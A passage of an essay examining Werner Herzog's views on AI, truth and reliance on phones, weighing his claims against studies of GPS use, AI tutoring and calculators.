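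This defence is decent but incomplete. Herzog's disclosures tend to come in interviews and books that many viewers will never see, and someone watching a documentary about Kuwait may reasonably assume that the quotations are real. Pressly also asks what makes one deep truth truer than another, which disclosure can't settle. A conspiracy theorist could admit to making up the details and still insist that the plot is true in a deeper sense. Herzog offers no way to tell his deep truths from the conspiracy theorist's, and World Literature Today's *The Future of Truth by Werner Herzog* criticises him for never reaching any depth on the subject.

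The defence allows Herzog to condemn deception, whether a person or a program produces it. The Infinite Conversation isn't deceptive, since Miceli tells visitors what it is, but Herzog can still complain that it is bad, as he does.

### Hope and vigilance

Herzog's praise for AI is as sweeping as his warnings. He told O'Brien that he didn't want to put it down completely because it has "glorious, magnificent possibilities", as Gizmodo quotes him. The A.V. Club's *Werner Herzog gazed upon the "empty and soulless" abyss of AI-generated movies* has "abilities" instead of "possibilities", and gives science, pharmaceuticals and transportation as the fields he listed. In the book he mentions vaccine design and expects rapid progress in biochemistry, robotics and quantum physics. He also writes that AI can give people ideas that never occurred to them. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 support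 this claim.

When Herzog weighs AI's dangers against its benefits, he usually calls for vigilance. He did so at a Los Angeles conference in November 2023, where, according to the Goethe-Institut, he argued that machine intelligence rests on limited data and that people can misuse it. In the best-known version, he told Der Spiegel, "We need not fear, but we must remain vigilant." The English text doesn't date the original interview, but the interviewer's mention of a prize Herzog had presented in Munich in December and other details suggest the last weeks of 2025.

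Herzog takes vigilance seriously. He was born in Munich in 1942 to parents who had both been early supporters of the Nazi party. He told Dubner that this history made him feel he had to watch what is happening, and that he would instantly take up arms against neo-Nazis if necessary. His vigilance about technology is milder. He told O'Brien that prehistoric foragers learned to be suspicious of poisonous berries without hating nature, and that people can treat the internet and their phones the same way.

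The berry comparison works well for deepfakes, because each person can learn to doubt what arrives on a screen. It doesn't help much with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Being suspicious doesn't protect a civilian from a drone, and protection from these dangers has to come from laws, treaties and military commanders. Herzog uses the same word for both kinds of danger and, in the Der Spiegel and Freakonomics Radio interviews, proposes no rules for either.

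### Hype and extinction

Herzog never uses the word "hype" in the Freakonomics Radio interview or in the English text of the Der Spiegel one. He comes closest to the subject when Dubner asks about competition from AI. He repeats his verdict that AI films are lifeless imitations and concludes, "There's no artificial intelligence that really would challenge me." His answer plays down the claims people make for AI in the arts, but it doesn't make him a sceptic about AI in general. In *The Future of Truth* he makes as large a claim as most technology companies do, writing that people are going to experience "a reinterpretation of our role in reality".

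In those two interviews he also says nothing about AI escaping human control or causing human extinction. *Lo and Behold* raised a similar danger in 2016, but it was Elon Musk who made the argument about an AI starting a war, and Herzog answered it with a joke.

He does expect humanity to die out, but for reasons other than AI. He told Der Spiegel that the species probably won't last very long, partly because humans are biologically more fragile than many other mammals and even than beetles or microbes. He also thinks people have made themselves very vulnerable by depending on technology, and he returns to his 2016 worry about the internet failing. His example is Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when his wife was in New York and people in southern Manhattan had to climb 54 floors in the dark. He gave O'Brien another reason, saying that exterminating the elephants would probably lead to human self-destruction.

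These are weak arguments for extinction. A single human is easy to kill, but more than eight billion live across every continent, and most of lower Manhattan had its power back within a week. The arguments also don't involve a machine pursuing its own goals, so neither people who fear an AI catastrophe nor people who dismiss the idea can claim Herzog's support. He told Der Spiegel that the prospect of extinction does not make him anxious.

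## Why he owns no mobile phone and warns against relying on devices

In 2025 Herzog told Fortune that AI hadn't really affected him because he didn't use it, and he didn't even own a mobile phone. He does use email, and he answers strangers who write with a serious request, some of them only 15 years old. He had been telling interviewers much the same for about a decade. By the end of September 2025, however, he seems to have bought a phone.

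*Werner Herzog Had To Get a Cellphone Because the Future Is Terrible* (Sanford, 2025) retells a story Herzog told Conan O'Brien. Herzog could not get his car out of a train station in Dublin without downloading an app, so he bought a phone. He keeps it switched off and has it only to avoid getting stuck like that again. The episode's entry on the television database TheTVDB, *Werner Herzog Returns* (2025), also mentions him "finally acquiring a cell phone". The episode came out a day after the Fortune article, but Fortune had interviewed him some weeks earlier, so he may have bought the phone after that interview.

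But in October he told the German news agency dpa that he has no smartphone and occasionally borrows one, for instance when somebody has to pick him up. The interview appeared in NewsX's *Werner Herzog* (2025). Around the end of the year he again denied owning a smartphone, according to Cinema Without Borders' *Der Spiegel's Interview with Werner Herzog*. A parking app needs a smartphone, so either he got rid of his or he doesn't count a phone that he never switches on. The second seems more likely, since he had already made an exception for emergencies in Vice's *Werner Herzog Thinks Pokémon Go Is Unnecessary and Perplexing* (2016). His claim to own no phone probably means that he doesn't use one in daily life.

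Herzog's Instagram account is genuine, but he doesn't operate it. One of his sons talked him into having it. Herzog told Der Spiegel that he emails clips to his son, who "somehow" uploads them. The account had 553,000 followers when dpa asked him about it, and he said he didn't know whether that was a lot. He also told dpa that his lack of a smartphone was not a statement, and that he was not old-fashioned but "right at the forefront", since he was working with virtual reality and had taken a role in an animated film.

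### His reasons

He gave most of his reasons in 2016. He told Fragoso, in *Werner Herzog Is Ready for the End of the World*, that he did without a phone "for cultural reasons", because he didn't want to be available all the time or to depend on information from it. He had once sat at dinner with friends whose teenage daughter began texting under the table after five minutes and was only physically present for the next hour and a half. He told Tsukayama that he likes to sit across a table from the person he is talking to, that he likes knowing no hacker or hostile government can track him, and that he is "not delegating my examination of the world to, let's say, applications".

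Only the last of these reasons is about thinking. Most of the others don't apply to a phone that stays switched off, which may be why he didn't much mind buying one in Dublin.

Frugality may also be part of the reason. In Complex's *Werner Herzog on Kanye, Quantum Physics, and Going Viral* (2016), he said he owned hardly anything and had one pair of shoes apart from sandals and hiking boots. According to TheTVDB, he told O'Brien that going hungry as a child taught him to reject consumer culture. He doesn't object to all machines, though. He told Complex that his laptop and car are tools. He acknowledged to Fragoso that a phone is useful for finding out about a traffic jam, and that it is "very fine" if someone snowbound in Utah can call a state trooper and get a helicopter.

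### Second-hand experience

Herzog makes his fullest case against relying on devices in the Fortune interview. He says young people who have depended too much on social media and phones "will really struggle in their lives". In his view, they experience reality second-hand, through apps, so they never learn certain skills and will find it very hard to adapt when they have to deal with what he calls "the barefoot reality".

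Herzog's example is an acquaintance from a recent job who had never learned the streets of Los Angeles and could not find the way across five blocks without Google Maps. This illustrates his point well, but it is only one person, and Los Angeles is an odd city to choose. Long before smartphones, many drivers there kept a street atlas in the car because they couldn't find their way without one.

He recommends walking and reading instead. He told Fortune that he finds new ideas and new thinking "on foot". In 2016 he told Fragoso that the world reveals itself to those who travel on foot, and he has repeated the line, nearly word for word, ever since. He doesn't explain why. Presumably someone on foot has to choose the route, can't skip the dull parts and meets people they hadn't planned to meet.

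Herzog complained to Boston University in 2019 that students no longer read enough because everyone is on Twitter and Facebook, and he thinks nobody can make films about the world without reading. He told Der Spiegel that he hardly watches films. He always keeps 100 to 150 books in the house, including works by Hölderlin, Kleist and Büchner, because he must be able to reach for them at once if he wakes at three in the morning.

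Books are second-hand experience too, since a reader of Tolstoy has not fought at Borodino. If Herzog objected to everything that comes between a person and the world, he would have to reject Kleist as well as Google Maps. His objection would be stronger if it depended on how much effort is left to the person. The reader of a long novel has to imagine a battlefield and keep track of dozens of characters, while a driver using a navigation app only has to follow directions. That standard would allow a demanding video game or a good online lecture as well as Tolstoy.

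The emails he gets from teenagers also complicate the picture of a lost generation. He told Der Spiegel that 15-year-olds in Montana or somewhere in Brazil now find his 1970s films through the internet and email him to ask how he hypnotised the actors in *Heart of Glass* (1976). He describes his young fans' questions as intelligent and unusual. These teenagers are a small, self-selected group, but they are the young people he hears from.

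### Delegated dreams

At the end of the Fortune interview, Herzog extends the point to AI. He worries about how much people want to delegate to technology and asks, "Do you want to delegate your dreams to artificial intelligence?" He put nearly the same question to Der Spiegel, but asked about thinking as well as dreaming.

He leaves "dreams" undefined. Elsewhere in the Fortune interview he uses the word for films (Hollywood, he says, produces the collective dreams of the world) and for things people long for, like the mysterious giant elephants in his documentary *Ghost Elephants*. Both senses fit. A navigation app finds the route, but its user still decides where to go. A chatbot's user can hand over that decision too, by asking what to write about, which career to choose or what to say to an estranged brother, and taking the first answer. If people lose the skills they don't practise,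 they risk losing the ability to work out what they want, which is much more serious than getting lost.

That is probably the strongest form of his worry, but he raises it as a question and doesn't argue for an answer. Asking a chatbot for ideas, like asking a friend, doesn't have to mean giving up one's own. It depends on whether the person still judges the suggestions, and Herzog doesn't say how often people do.

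### San Sebastián, September 2026

Herzog gave young people advice about technology at a San Sebastián film festival press conference on 18 September 2026. ABC Color quotes him, in Spanish translation, telling them not to live a life dictated by algorithms and to be very careful with artificial intelligence. *Werner Herzog, Premio Donostia* (Villuendas, 2026), published by the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, adds that he introduced this advice by saying he wanted to be very clear with the young. *Herzog* (Ugarte Irizar, 2026), in the Basque newspaper Berria, reports that he spoke in favour of guarding one's attention in a world where algorithms dominate.

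Six days later, taz published its interview with him. Abeltshauser quotes him urging people to make sure they don't hand their thinking over to "irgendwelchen Algorithmen" (some algorithms or other). His verb, *überliefern*, is an old-fashioned word for handing somebody over, for instance to an enemy. He also repeats his line about the world opening itself to people on foot.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows. The term covers nearly everything software does, but Herzog seems to have two kinds in mind. One ranks posts and videos to determine what people see next, which fits the remark about attention. The other is a chatbot that writes the essay or makes the plan, which fits the remark about thinking. People can escape the first by choosing what to watch, while with a chatbot they only need to do some of the work themselves before they ask. Herzog's own position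 on ranking is slightly awkward, since Instagram uses it to show his clips to people who don't yet follow him.

In 2016 Herzog presented this as a personal preference. He told Tsukayama that he was not promoting the life of the West Virginia musicians around their fire, and that trying it with 2,000 fireplaces in Central Park would be silly. He now tells other people what to do, so it is fair to ask for better evidence than a story about an acquaintance.

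### Studies of navigation and AI

Researchers have tested something close to the Google Maps example. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS over their lives. The drivers then navigated virtual environments without it. Those with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory.

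On its own this is only a correlation, and people with a poor sense of direction might simply use GPS more. The researchers checked this and found that feeling they had a poor sense of direction was not what led the heavy users to GPS. They also retested 13 of the drivers three years later. The more these drivers had used GPS in the meantime, the more steeply they had declined in the kind of spatial memory that relies on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps build mental maps. This is consistent with GPS causing the decline, but 13 people is a very small sample, the researchers did not randomly assign drivers to use or avoid GPS, and someone whose memory is failing for another reason might also start to use it more.

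The evidence on AI and learning is stronger because it includes a randomised experiment. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey during mathematics lessons. Some students practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, some with a version instructed to give hints rather than answers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48%, and the hinting version raised them by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had used the hinting version scored about the same.

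Students were randomly assigned to the versions, so the chatbot very likely caused the drop. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, but students seem to have done worse because they got answers without working them out, and a better model would make that easier. The experiment covered a few lessons in one subject, so it can't show whether a generation will struggle in life. It does suggest that the tool's design matters a lot, and Herzog doesn't distinguish between designs in his warnings.

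The evidence for adults at work is thinner. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI in their jobs and collected 936 examples of its use. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relied on people's own accounts of how hard they thought, at one point in time. Trusting the AI may make people careless, or people may trust it most on easy tasks that need little thought.

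Herzog may hold a view that fits the Turkish result. According to Spoken Goods' automated summary of the O'Brien conversation, *Werner Herzog Returns* (2025), he compared AI to a calculator, which people should use only once they understand the mathematics. This is more useful advice than "be careful", but automated summaries can mix up speakers, so the remark may be O'Brien's.

### The case for delegating

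The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. Someone who doesn't have to plan a route, for example, can think about the meeting they're travelling to. Herzog should understand this better than most people, because directing a film is largely delegation. Other people operate the camera, play the parts and record the sound, and the film is still considered his. He keeps the decisions that matter to him and delegates the rest, and a person who uses AI to format a bibliography could be doing the same.

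People have made the same complaint about earlier tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects that writing will make people forgetful. Teachers and parents had similar worries about pocket calculators. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) pooled 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at pencil-and-paper math, except in fourth grade.

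This history is a good reason to doubt predictions of ruin, but it doesn't show that nothing was lost. The king was probably right that people who can write things down memorise less, though most of them thought the exchange was worthwhile. AI may also be a harder case than the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left students the rest of mathematics. The argument from delegation depends on people having something else to put the saved effort into, and a system that can do most kinds of mental work leaves them less.

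The objection that Herzog is privileged is harder for him to answer. "Everything important still reaches me," he told dpa, but that is partly because other people carry phones. His son runs the Instagram account, and somebody lends him a device when he needs a lift. A courier who gets shifts through an app, or a blind person who uses a phone to read street signs, would find it much harder to do without one. Even Herzog gave in when he needed to get his car out. Still, the objection weakens his example more than his advice, because he isn't asking young people to throw their phones away, and a courier loses little by walking five blocks without the map.
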